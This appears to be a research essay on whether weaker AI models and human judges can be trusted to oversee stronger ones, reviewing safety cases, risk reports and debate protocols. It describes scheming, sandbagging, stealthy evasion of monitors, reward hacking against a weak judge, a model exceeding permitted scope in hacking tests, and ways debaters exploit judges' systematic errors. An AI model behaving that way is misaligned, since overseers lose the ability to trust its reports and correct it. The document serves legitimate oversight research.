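AI developers also use a weaker model, which they believe is unable or unlikely to work against them, to review a stronger model's actions. The weaker model blocks actions that look harmful or passes them to a person.

A weaker model reviewing a stronger one can miss a harmful action by mistake, and developers can estimate how often this happens by planting known examples. It might also recognise a harmful action and let it through. Trusting the weaker model mainly means believing that it won't do this. Planted examples reveal less about this risk, because a model might report them and still stay silent in a real case.

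The most detailed public arguments for this belief are about developers' strongest models, but they also apply to the weaker models used as reviewers, since a skill that a developer's strongest model lacks is probably missing from its weaker ones. An older model may also remain a plausible reviewer after these arguments no longer hold for the newest one.

However, which model is weaker depends on the skill. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 hard software tasks and found that it generally did better than an early version of its predecessor, Claude Mythos Preview. But on Anthropic's own test of how well a model can substitute for the company's researchers, the predecessor scored 54.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3%, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Risk Report*. The reviewer also may not be much weaker than the model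 it watches. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), describes using one frontier agent to monitor another as typical.

### Four grounds for trust

An *inability argument* is an argument that a model lacks the skills to cause the harm. It is attractive because it requires no assumptions about what the model is inclined to do. Evidence that the model can do more than its tests suggested would defeat the argument. The tests may have been too easy, people may have given the model better tools since, or the model may have done badly on purpose (*sandbagging*).

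Tests that are too easy are already a problem. METR's 38 tasks could not establish an upper limit on Mythos 5's abilities, although METR judged from all the evidence that the model probably could not fully automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher. METR pointed out in a review that this judgement depended mainly on a survey of 16 staff members, because the model had already reached the top of most of the relevant tests. These examples concern research skills, not deception, but any argument that a model lacks an ability needs tests that the model can fail.

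A developer may also argue that if earlier models with similar training never worked against their developers, the next one probably won't either. This argument fails if the record of those earlier models is incomplete, or if the new model differs from them in some way that matters.

*Alignment tests* put a model in simulated situations where it could deceive or sabotage, and researchers watch what it does. These tests lose their value if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test, or if they leave out the situation that matters. Bad behaviour outside the tests is also evidence against their results. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a hacking test by UK AISI in which Mythos 5 went beyond the permitted scope in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. The testers had deliberately turned on internet access,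 and the model's usual safeguards against hacking were off.

The remaining reason to trust the weaker model is what developers know about how they trained it. If training never rewarded the model for deceiving them, it had less opportunity to learn to do so. This argument would fail if they discovered that training did reward deception, or that it had made the other evidence less reliable. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic disclosed in its latest risk report that grading during training had put pressure on models' written reasoning. A model rewarded for reasoning that looks good may learn to write what the grader likes, and people then learn less from reading that reasoning.

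Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that developers must be able to make with confidence: that training gave the model no incentive to subvert them, that strong tests found no tendency to do so, that the model never attempted subversion during internal use, and that they would detect any reasoning aimed at subversion. The claims about tests and internal use depend on the claim about detection, because finding no subversion is weak evidence if developers would have missed it.

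### DeepMind's case for Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google DeepMind's *Evaluating frontier models for stealth and situational awareness* (Phuong et al., 2025) makes a detailed inability argument about *scheming*, which means knowingly and deceptively pursuing an aim that the developers did not intend. Phuong and colleagues tested models for two abilities that they consider necessary for scheming. *Situational awareness* is the ability to work out facts about one's own deployment and use them, and *stealth* is the ability to reason about oversight and get around it. They argue that a model that fails these tests very likely cannot scheme successfully in deployment.

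The argument has two branches:

- To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both the stealth of a top human expert and at least basic situational awareness.
- Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.

If both statements are true, Gemini 2.5 Pro cannot cause severe harm by scheming. DeepMind only has to show that the model lacks one ability, which is easier than proving that its aims are good.

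The stealth requirement is based on a comparison with employees. The argument is that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over the company, so an AI under similar oversight would need similar skill to do the same.

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, spent about four person-months examining this argument. They looked for severe harm that people had caused under ordinary oversight without any special stealth, and give two main examples:

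- On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty configuration update. It crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone.
- On August 1, 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes. The firm lost over $460 million.

At both CrowdStrike and Knight Capital, one bad change went out through a privileged channel, and the ordinary checks did not stop it. CrowdStrike is the better example because Knight Capital lost less than half of the $1 billion that the reviewers used as their financial threshold for severe harm. The reviewers chose their own threshold because Phuong and colleagues had not defined the term.

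These were accidents, while DeepMind's argument concerns a model that means to do harm. But checks that let through a careless author's bad change might also let through an identical change made deliberately. Stealth still matters for a plan that takes many steps over several weeks, because someone might notice one of them, but it matters much less for damage that is complete within an hour.

Without the stealth requirement, poor stealth would no longer show that the model is safe, so DeepMind would have to show that the model lacks situational awareness. Barrett and colleagues found only weak support for the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks even basic situational awareness in real use. They found moderate support for a narrower claim, that current models do not reliably show the particular behaviours in the tests. On stealth, they likewise found moderate support for poor performance on DeepMind's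 tasks but weak support for a lack of stealth in deployment.

Several things separate the tests from real use. The safety case does not rule out sandbagging or specify which tools or memory the model would have. It covers "internal deployment", which could mean a small research group or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees and products such as Search and Android. DeepMind also has commercial reasons to improve situational awareness, which makes a model more useful. The reviewers therefore want such a case to specify what observation would invalidate it.

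They applied the standard for a high-stakes deployment decision, although it is unclear whether DeepMind used the argument to make one or meant it only as research. They also fault the paper for not proving that the model did not sandbag, though probably nobody could prove this for a large neural network today. They praise DeepMind for setting out its reasoning unusually clearly, which made the weak premise easy to find.

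The stealth requirement looks even less secure for a model that works as a reviewer. Approving a harmful change takes one word and may look like an honest mistake. In simulations of high-stakes work, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues observed frontier models mislabelling transcripts to influence what happened later. The scenarios were artificial and the models were strong, so the results do not show that weaker reviewers do this in practice. But a model that could not carry out a long secret plan might still give a dishonest verdict.

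### Anthropic's first claim

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers the company's models as of July 15. The most capable were Mythos 5 and an internal model called Model 2, which was slightly stronger overall. One part of the report examines the risk that a model with access to important systems might misuse them in ways that make a later catastrophe more likely, for example by undermining safety research.

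Anthropic divides the possible misalignment into three kinds. It may already be known. It may be unknown and *pervasive*, appearing across a wide range of situations. Or it may be unknown and *context-dependent*, appearing so rarely that tests could plausibly miss it. For each kind,

risk = chance that it occurs × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent.

The formula is true by definition, so the argument depends on the evidence for each factor. Much of that evidence assumes Claim 1, "Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities." Covert capabilities are abilities that let a model deliberately undermine the oversight Anthropic uses to evaluate and control it. Support for the claim comes from tests in which models were poor at reasoning without writing out their steps, leaving things out of their written reasoning, disguising their actions, and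 misbehaving selectively.

| Later claim | Why Claim 1 matters |
|---|---|
| 2. Known misalignment has low expected harm | The misbehaviour that people have seen is probably not a small part of something worse |
| 3. Unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely | Tests and everyday use would probably have revealed it |
| 4. Unknown, severe and context-dependent misalignment has low expected harm | The same, with less confidence because it appears less often |
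| 5. Safeguards would probably prevent catastrophe from known or context-dependent misalignment | Monitoring would probably catch at least one attempt |
| 6. Safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent catastrophe from unknown pervasive misalignment | Monitoring would have to catch a model that had passed every earlier check |

Claims 7 and 8 cover the completeness of the list of threats and the risk that someone deliberately makes a model misaligned.

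A calculation shows how much Claim 1 contributes. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new model is seriously misaligned, and that tests would expose this 95% of the time if the model could not hide it. An aligned model always passes. If the model passes, the chance that it is misaligned falls to

(0.10 × 0.05) / (0.10 × 0.05 + 0.90) ≈ 0.55%.

Now suppose a misaligned model has a 20% chance of being good at hiding, in which case the tests expose it only 10% of the time. The chance that the tests miss a misaligned model rises from 5% to 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 90% = 22%. After a pass, the chance of misalignment is 2.4%, more than four times as high as before. Improving the tests so that they expose 99% of the models that can't hide would reduce this only to 2.0%, while halving the chance of good hiding would reduce it to 1.5%. The figures are illustrative, but they show why Anthropic put this claim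 first.

According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic accepts that many of its other claims would fail if Claim 1 were false. He thinks Claim 1 is probably true for now, but disputes Claim 6. He argues that if pervasive misalignment existed undetected, the safeguards would already have missed it, so there would be little reason to expect them to prevent the harm. Anthropic words Claim 6 cautiously, and its overall conclusion depends more on such misalignment being very unlikely.

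### The case for Anthropic's reasoning

Anthropic does not need any single safeguard to be excellent. A catastrophe would require a model to be seriously misaligned, pass the alignment tests, act on the misalignment in a way that could do great damage, and avoid correction until the damage was done. Even moderately strong evidence against each step could make the whole sequence very unlikely.

Anthropic expects that a model trying to cause this kind of harm would usually need many attempts, that many of them would happen where monitors are watching, and that staff could respond after detecting one. Even a mediocre monitor can be enough to catch a model that makes many attempts. If monitors have only a 20% chance of catching each attempt, independently of the others, the chance that they catch at least one in 20 is 1 − 0.8²⁰, or almost 99%.

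The same monitor is not enough against a single harmful act, because it misses the harm in one attempt 80% of the time. CrowdStrike's update was one attempt. It also matters that the monitor's misses are independent across attempts. If the model had a skill that worked against the monitor every time, further attempts would add no protection, just as adding AI judges did not help in Iyengar's data when the judges shared blind spots. Claim 1 is meant to exclude such a skill.

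Anthropic's researchers have also deliberately trained models to be misaligned. The models' bad behaviour was not subtle, which suggests that severe misalignment would be easy to notice if it arose by accident. This evidence is useful because it tests the detection methods on a problem known to exist. But misalignment designed for an experiment may be easier to spot than the kind nobody intended, and Anthropic became less confident in this argument after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

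### What earlier models can show

Anthropic supports Claim 3 partly by noting that earlier Claude models showed no severe and pervasive misalignment. This argument depends on a reliable record of what those models did.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a gap in that record. In July, the company searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests in which Claude might have had internet access and found three cases where models had broken into real systems. The search missed another set of transcripts, which staff noticed in August while collecting material for METR. Those transcripts contained a fourth case, from January, involving an early version of Opus 4.6.

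In all four cases, Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a setup error had connected it to the real internet, so the incidents are poor evidence of a hidden plan against Anthropic. They are better evidence that a serious event can go unnoticed in the company's records for seven months, even when the model has not tried to conceal it.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An automated first stage selected 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar severity. This is reassuring because a model that often misbehaved in obvious ways would probably have left some trace in so many transcripts.

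The search looked only for signs of internet access, not for disloyal behaviour in general. The company also used Claude to collect evidence about Claude, so the result depends partly on the reviewer being trustworthy. The reviewer found all four known incidents, which is useful but limited evidence that it is reliable. If each incident were an independent test, a reviewer that catches only 47% of such cases would still have a 5% chance of catching all four. The evidence is weaker than this calculation implies, because all four incidents came from tests built by the same outside partner.

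Over the past year, Anthropic has become less confident that its models pose little risk of sabotage. In February 2026, it rated the risk from Opus 4.6 as "very low but not negligible". In April, it called the risk from Mythos Preview "very low, but higher than for previous models". In August, it rated the risk as "low". The claims would have supported "very low", but Anthropic chose the higher rating because it had become more uncertain, which it later linked to the incidents in hacking tests.

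The August report also lists four main limitations:

- Models might have stronger covert capabilities than Anthropic believes.
- Abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models get larger.
- Models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.
- Some context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than expected.

A sudden change might show up in the next round of tests. The other three limitations are harder to deal with because they could apply without making the test results look any worse.

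### METR's reviews

METR reviewed the misalignment section of the report in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to the safeguards and the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

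This was a fairly light review, based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact it, but redacted nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues did not change their conclusions during the company's checks.

Anthropic and METR agree on the rating for different reasons. Anthropic argues that its models are probably not seriously misaligned and that its safeguards would probably stop them if they were. METR agrees mostly because of what the models cannot do, so the next large improvement in capability could end its agreement even if Anthropic's training and monitoring stayed the same.

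METR had earlier found some support for the inability argument. One of its researchers spent weeks testing Anthropic's monitoring software from inside the company, and METR (2026) concluded that defeating the software would be very hard for the models of that time.

Assessing capability is getting harder, though. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes Anthropic as "less confident" in an assessment of Model 2 than in those of prior reports, because its most concrete task-based tests no longer registered improvements. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, covers the danger that AI could greatly speed up AI research. METR, which had much more access to private data for this review, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought they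 might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

METR's reasoning is fairly favorable to using a weaker reviewer. If limited capability is the best reason to trust a model, that reason still applies to an older model after newer ones have surpassed it. But the same limits that make the older model unlikely to deceive anyone may also make it worse at understanding the stronger model's work. A developer who chooses an older reviewer because it is more trustworthy may have to accept that it will miss more.

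### Judgement and proof

Trust in a verified controller also depends on assumptions, but engineers can say exactly what follows from them. For the cart on its track, the proof covers every state inside the ellipse, including states that nobody tested. If the motor is too weak, the engineers know which step of the proof fails and can measure how much force the motor supplies.

Nobody has a comparable proof that a language model will review honestly. The evidence covers the cases people have tried, and they have to judge how far it applies to the next one. Suppose a reviewer handles 10,000 test cases without letting any known harm through. For an ordinary component such as a brake, the same record under realistic conditions would be good evidence of a low failure rate, because a brake works the same way whether or not it is being tested. A model that recognises a test might behave differently,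 in which case the 10,000 results would be weak evidence of how it behaves in real use, and another 10,000 of the same kind would not help much.

Engineers do not always have proofs either. When Boeing adapted the 747's control laws for the 777, it relied partly on the 747's service record. But engineers can compare two aircraft and work out which differences affect the control laws, while nobody can yet reliably say which differences in training would make a newer language model less honest than an older one. The older model's good record is therefore weaker evidence that the newer one can be trusted.

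This kind of trust can still be reasonable. Anthropic's evidence comes from several sources, and METR reached the same rating despite doubting much of the argument. But the conclusion is a judgement in words such as "low" and "very unlikely", and it stands in for P(trust fails) in the risk calculation. A developer who can say only that the reviewer is "very unlikely" to be disloyal has no basis for advertising a one-in-a-million guarantee for a system that depends on that reviewer.

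## What does scalable oversight assume about the judge?

An honest reviewer can still be wrong. When an AI model writes a long contract or a large piece of software, a person or a weaker model may be unable to tell whether the work is any good. *Scalable oversight* covers methods meant to let a weaker overseer judge a stronger AI reliably. Developers mostly intend these methods for training, where the overseer's verdicts become the reward that shapes the stronger model. A wrong verdict does lasting damage because it trains the model to give more answers of the same kind.

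### How a debate works

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed training AI systems through *debate*:

1. One AI answers a question.
2. A second AI, often a copy of the first, argues that the answer is wrong.
3. The two take turns replying to each other.
4. A judge, who may be a person or a weaker model, decides which of them is right.
5. Training rewards the winner at the loser's expense, and the process starts again with a new question.

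The judge doesn't need to know the answer. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI that has made a large change to a program. A critic claims that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The AI traces the function step by step to show that the value is right. The critic disputes one step, which uses a library of ready-made code. The AI cites the library's documentation, and the critic replies that the program uses a different version of the library. The judge now only has to look up the version number.

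The method depends on true claims being easier to defend than false ones. Each AI earns its reward by exposing the other's errors, so when one makes a false claim, the other should raise an objection that the judge can check.

### A theorem about long arguments

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) proved a precise version of this idea. Suppose the first AI has to write out its whole argument in 10,000 steps, each small enough for a person to check. If the conclusion is false, an honest critic can work through the argument and name the first wrong step, and the judge checks only that one. If the argument is sound, the judge will uphold whichever step a dishonest critic attacks. In both cases one judgement settles the debate, and one would still be enough if the argument had a million steps.

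The full theorem says that a fixed number of human judgements is enough, however long the argument. The honest side needs an amount of computation that grows only as some fixed power of the size of the problem, even if its opponent has unlimited computing power. The proof assistant Lean has checked the main theorem for judges who make random errors, so any weakness is more likely to be in the assumptions:

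- *Accuracy.* The theorem treats human judgement as an *oracle*, a source that answers one small question at a time. It counts a conclusion as correct if very extensive human checking would approve it. The oracle may be noisy, but its errors must be independent.
- *Effort.* A person makes a few careful judgements per debate.
- *Structure.* A complete argument exists that people could check given enough time, and the AI can write it out.

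No human judges the answers once the trained model is in use. The user accepts the first AI's output unless the second AI points out a flaw. The second AI is therefore a trusted component, and the evidence for trusting it is that training went well.

### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Writing out every step takes a lot of work. In the software example, it would mean documenting how and why every piece of the code works. An earlier form of debate avoids this. The first AI splits its claim into subclaims, the critic picks one to challenge, and they repeat this until the subclaim is simple enough for the judge.

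This creates the *obfuscated arguments problem*, in which a dishonest debater can split an easy question into hard ones. Suppose the question is whether a very large number is prime, when it is actually the product of two large primes. Both AIs can use a fast test to learn that the number is not prime, but no fast method is known for finding its factors. The dishonest AI claims that the number is prime, divides the possible factors into ten ranges, and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. The critic knows that at least one of these claims is false but not which, so it has to guess. If only one piece of the argument is flawed, a critic that must choose among ten claims in each of six rounds will find the flaw once in a million debates. Beth Barnes reported in 2020 that such arguments had arisen in experiments without anyone planning them.

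In the protocol that Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed in 2025, the critic no longer has to find the flaw. They call the first AI the *prover* and the second the *estimator*:

1. The prover answers the question, and the estimator states how likely it thinks each answer is. The prover earns more if the estimator's probabilities favour its answer.
2. The prover splits its claim into a few subclaims.
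3. The estimator assigns probabilities to the subclaims.
4. The prover picks a subclaim and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high or too low.
5. They repeat this with the chosen subclaim. At each round, the prover earns a reward if it correctly predicted the direction of an inconsistency in the estimator's probabilities.
6. In the last round, the judge's answer replaces the estimator's as the standard.

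Suppose one of ten subclaims is false and neither AI knows which. The estimator can consistently say that the main claim is false and that each subclaim is 90% likely to be true, because it expects exactly one subclaim to fail. Whichever subclaim the prover picks is probably true, so the estimate is off by only ten percentage points, or by at most one point if the prover hides the flaw again in the next round. The prover therefore gains little from an argument whose flaw nobody can find.

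Under this protection, an honest prover may lose even when its answer is true. It can be sure of winning only if its argument is *stable*, meaning that small doubts about the subclaims cannot add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. Suppose two thirds of studies find that a drug works, and the claim is that most studies do. The claim fails only if at least a quarter of the favourable studies are wrong. If each has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of this is at most 4%, however the errors are linked. A proof with 100 essential steps is much less stable, because a 1% chance of error in each step could add up to a 100% chance that the proof fails.

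If an honest prover knows only an unstable argument, the protocol rejects a true answer. This makes the method less useful but no less safe, because instability does not cause it to accept false answers. A gate that blocks whatever it cannot certify has a similar drawback.

| Assumption about | Doubly-efficient debate | Prover-estimator debate |
|---|---|---|
| The judge's accuracy | Right, apart from independent random errors | Right about the small question at the end |
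| The judge's effort | A fixed number of judgements | One judgement per debate |
| The question | Has a full argument that people could check and an AI can write out | Splits into a few subclaims at a time, which the honest prover can answer and which support the conclusion stably |

The number of subclaims must stay small, because each additional one multiplies the bound on the estimator's computation by about eight. The guarantee also concerns average rewards, so the judge may still be wrong in some debates. The proof shows that a good estimator exists, but it constructs one using the true answers, so in practice training would have to find one.

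An earlier version of this theorem was wrong because of how it defined stability, and three of its authors corrected it. But later theory has kept the assumption about the judge. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) still represents human judgement as an oracle.

### Amplification and weak-to-strong training

*Iterated amplification* tries to make the overseer more capable. A person splits a hard task into easier ones, AI assistants do those, and the person combines the results. Developers then train a new model to produce the combined result directly, and that model becomes the assistant for harder tasks. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, explain that this should be safe because everything the stronger AI learns to do comes from human supervision. That assumes the person splits the task correctly and notices if an assistant's answer is wrong. Obfuscated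 arguments are a problem here too, because a hard task can have a flaw in one part that neither the person nor the assistants can find.

*Weak-to-strong training* allows for an overseer who makes mistakes. Developers train a strong model on labels from a weaker supervisor, hoping that the model will learn the intended task and do it better than the supervisor. According to Dung and Mai, experiments in 2023 found this effect on some tasks but not all.

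Whether training on a supervisor's imperfect labels works depends on the kind of mistakes the supervisor makes. If the supervisor mislabels a random 20% of examples, most labels for each kind of example are still right, and the model can learn the correct pattern. If the supervisor mislabels every example of one kind, the labels fit a rule that includes the mistake, and a capable model may learn that rule.

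### Errors that repetition cannot remove

The same distinction matters for debate. If nine judges each err independently 10% of the time, the majority is wrong less than 0.1% of the time, but voting cannot correct a mistake they all share.

Even rare systematic errors can matter in a long argument. Suppose a sound argument has 1,000 steps, and each step has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of being one that people consistently misjudge. The chance that the argument contains at least one such step is 63%. A dishonest critic can then attack that step, and the judge will wrongly agree that it is a mistake.

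Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, considers a natural form of the assumption, that people are wrong on at most a small share ε of questions. Whether this is true depends on which questions are counted. People may misjudge only 1% of the questions they normally meet, but trained debaters choose which questions reach the judge. If the debaters learn to steer every debate to questions in that 1%, the judge is always wrong, even though the assumption still holds for normal questions.

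Irving suggests letting the critic overrule the judge on a share ε of questions, so that a claim wins only if its argument still holds with that many errors. Someone has to choose ε, and a reader asked how anyone could measure it for questions with no known answers. One option offered in reply, which the respondent admitted "isn't amazing", was to raise ε until the AI stops making progress on its task, then lower it a little. The safety margin would then depend on how large ε can be while the AI still makes progress.

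*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer et al., 2026) shows the effect of a judge's systematic errors. Researchers at Google DeepMind trained a model on competition-style mathematics problems, using only a weaker model's verdicts as the reward. The reward for each answer was the average of eight assessments by this judge. Even with this averaging, the reward rose during training while the share of correct answers fell, because the model was learning to write wrong answers that the judge would accept. The judge's written assessments also shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

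With a critic, accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.8%, compared with 72.6% without one and 77.3% for a model trained on the true answers. Accuracy also stayed near its peak instead of falling. This matters more than the higher peak because, where nobody knows the true answers, developers couldn't tell when accuracy had peaked and so wouldn't know when to stop training.

The debates worked only because Kenton and colleagues limited the critic's replies to 150 words. In early trials without a limit, the critic wrote at length and won almost every debate. Kenton and colleagues believe debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge unless designers restrict them. But 150 words may be too few to explain a subtle error.

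Another of their experiments tested the hope that truth is easier to defend. They used the true answers to train the model as a judge, and it learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones. But when they rewarded it for persuading the weaker judge of the correct verdict, it improved only slowly. In the theorem, an honest debater who can point to the error wins, but in this experiment the weaker judge often remained unpersuaded.

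### How reliable are human judges?

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied people who knew that an AI was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". In the first of two experiments, 192 people each answered four questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers, and the AI was right about three of the four. They answered alone, then questioned the AI and answered again. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but they would have scored 75% by agreeing with the AI every time.

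Half of the participants had also read arguments for both answers, a simple form of debate. This made no clear difference to their overall accuracy, but they did better on the questions where the AI was wrong. Those are the cases that matter for oversight, because a judge who always agrees with an AI that is right 75% of the time scores 75% without catching any errors.

The second experiment gave people much better conditions. The researchers paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each over several weeks, with about 20 minutes of online research per question. Half also received AI-written suggestions of what to check. Accuracy was 73% with the suggestions and 74% without them, and the AI was again right 75% of the time. After their research, participants were more confident in the AI's answers, including the wrong ones.

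Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed data from a 2022 study in which people working with an AI did better than either did alone. On factual questions, participants who exchanged more than one message with the AI were less likely to be right. The earlier success could be partly due to participants answering the questions they knew and accepting the AI's answers to the rest. That strategy stops helping once the AI can correctly answer every question the person can.

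Full debates have given more encouraging results. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested 507 people across five experiments. The questions were about little-known scientific and technological developments, and about half of the participants started with a false belief about the topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite answers. Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while accuracy was about 50% after participants questioned a single AI that argued for one answer. When groups of participants chose answers by weighted voting, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

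These improvements are real, but a judge who is right 57.6% of the time is still wrong in about two out of five debates. Carro and colleagues also say that the benefit carried over to related questions, but the evidence is weak because the increase from 50.6% to 58.4% could easily have occurred by chance.

People may judge debates less accurately when a debater uses rhetoric that appeals to their biases. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people each read one debate about who was guilty in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used jargon, extra length, faulty logic or an emphasis on early impressions. These styles moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not it was right. The researchers had kept only debates in which the style changed the verdict of at least one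 AI judge, so ordinary rhetoric may have less effect, but optimised training could find more effective styles.

### How reliable are AI judges?

Carro and colleagues gave the same kind of debates to AI judges. Reading a debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be chance. No method they tried for combining AI judges significantly improved accuracy, which fits Iyengar's finding that voting helps little when judges share blind spots.

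AI judges can also miss errors that are easy to check. Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, had nine models monitor an assistant that tells customers their own personal details and decide whether a reply contained another customer's data. In the easiest version, every reply that leaked data contained the wrong kind of information, such as a blood type instead of a delivery address. A 20-line program that checked for this was right every time. The models averaged 60.9% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%, and the best reached 70%.

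Xu then added a sentence telling the models to check whether the information was of the right kind. Average accuracy rose from 58.9% to 83.8% among the seven models that took both tests. Xu concludes that most of the gap came from the models not knowing what to check, rather than from a lack of ability, but does not explain the remaining 16.2 points. Current models may need less help, since the most capable models tested, which included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, are now old.

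Such an instruction helps only with errors someone has foreseen, and a person who knows what to check could write the 20-line program instead. In another test, models compared each reply with a second run of the same request. When told to compare only the requested detail, they caught 99.7% of leaks in that detail but 1.4% of leaks elsewhere in the reply. When told to flag any difference, they caught 90.4% of the leaks elsewhere but also flagged 75.7% of harmless replies.

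Sometimes the transcript contained nothing that could reveal a leak. No judge can do better than guessing in that case, which also follows from the inequality that Wan, Xie and colleagues proved for gates. The best response is to report that the question is undecidable, so that a fallback can take over. When Xu gave the models this option, they chose it only 12.6% of the time.

In another example, two frontier models approved an early version of Xu's own benchmark as sound. A simple statistical test then showed that the leaked value was the larger or later one in 25 of 28 comparable pairs, which gave the answer away. Correcting this flaw overturned three of Xu's findings.

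Research judgement is harder still, because no 20-line check can tell whether an idea is good. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could tell which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers preferred. The researchers discussed their disagreements before giving final scores, and the benchmark kept only the labels they were strongly confident in. On the resulting 92 pairs, an experienced researcher would agree with the labels an estimated 77% of the time, while the best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time.

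With only 92 pairs, the margin of error around 60% is about ten points, so the model may have been barely better than chance. The labels record what experts prefer, so even a perfect score wouldn't show that a model can predict which research will succeed.

### When judging is easier than doing

Supporters of scalable oversight reply that a judge doesn't need to be as capable as the AI it judges. Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2023) point to AlphaZero, a program that learned to play Go better than any human. No person could have told it which move to make, but anyone who knows the rules can work out who won. Sha's sorting program also relies on the fact that checking a result can be easier than producing it.

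The evidence supports this reply where a reliable check exists. In Xu's study, six models caught every leak once they had the customer's true data and a rule for comparing it with the reply they were checking. Kenton and colleagues' mathematics experiments give weaker support. Their judge could solve only 66.7% of the problems itself, but its verdicts helped train a model that solved 74.8%.

A debate also needs a critic that knows more than the judge. According to Kenton and colleagues, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found that debate without further training helps only when the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. That condition should become easier to meet as AI improves, which is an advantage over methods that depend on the judge alone.

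The reply is weakest for questions with no agreed test of a right answer. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that much AI safety research involves such questions, and that human judgement of this work is systematically flawed. They expect training to concentrate an AI's remaining mistakes where reviewers are least likely to notice them, even if the AI does not intend to deceive anyone. They also warn that debate has no good way to combine pieces of evidence that may share the same error.

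In their 2025 paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest a compromise in which debaters could supply computer-checked proofs for mathematical subclaims and use prover-estimator debate for the rest. This would take the least stable arguments away from the human judge. But whether an AI system is safe to release is largely an empirical question, and the judge would still have to answer the parts that no proof covers. Recchia and colleagues point out that people who evaluate a very capable AI may start by assuming it is also trustworthy, and participants in their study tended to become more confident in what the AI had told them after doing their own research.

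## How does the assumption weaken as AI grows more capable?

Those studies tested people and models against the AI systems available at the time. A developer who relies on the results needs them to hold next year as well, when the judge may be the same but the AI will be more capable.

A trusted component can become less trustworthy as AI grows more capable, even if the component itself doesn't change. An overseer that stays the same becomes less capable relative to the AI it monitors, while a more capable replacement is harder to verify as trustworthy. More capable systems also face situations for which nobody has certified the fallback. Once models can recognise tests, their good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence that they can be trusted.

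### An overseer that stays the same

The *capability gap* is the difference in ability between an overseer and the AI it oversees. One way to measure it is with METR's *time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimate that time horizons on largely software tasks double about every 3.6 months, or grow about tenfold per year. If that pace held, an overseer a year older than the AI it watches would manage tasks about a tenth as long, such as two hours of work when the newer model could do 20.

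This is an illustration, not a measurement of oversight. The pace looks fairly solid. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data in several ways, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. A 10% change would turn the factor of ten into a factor between 8 and 13. But the same factor can represent very different gaps in ability. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026).

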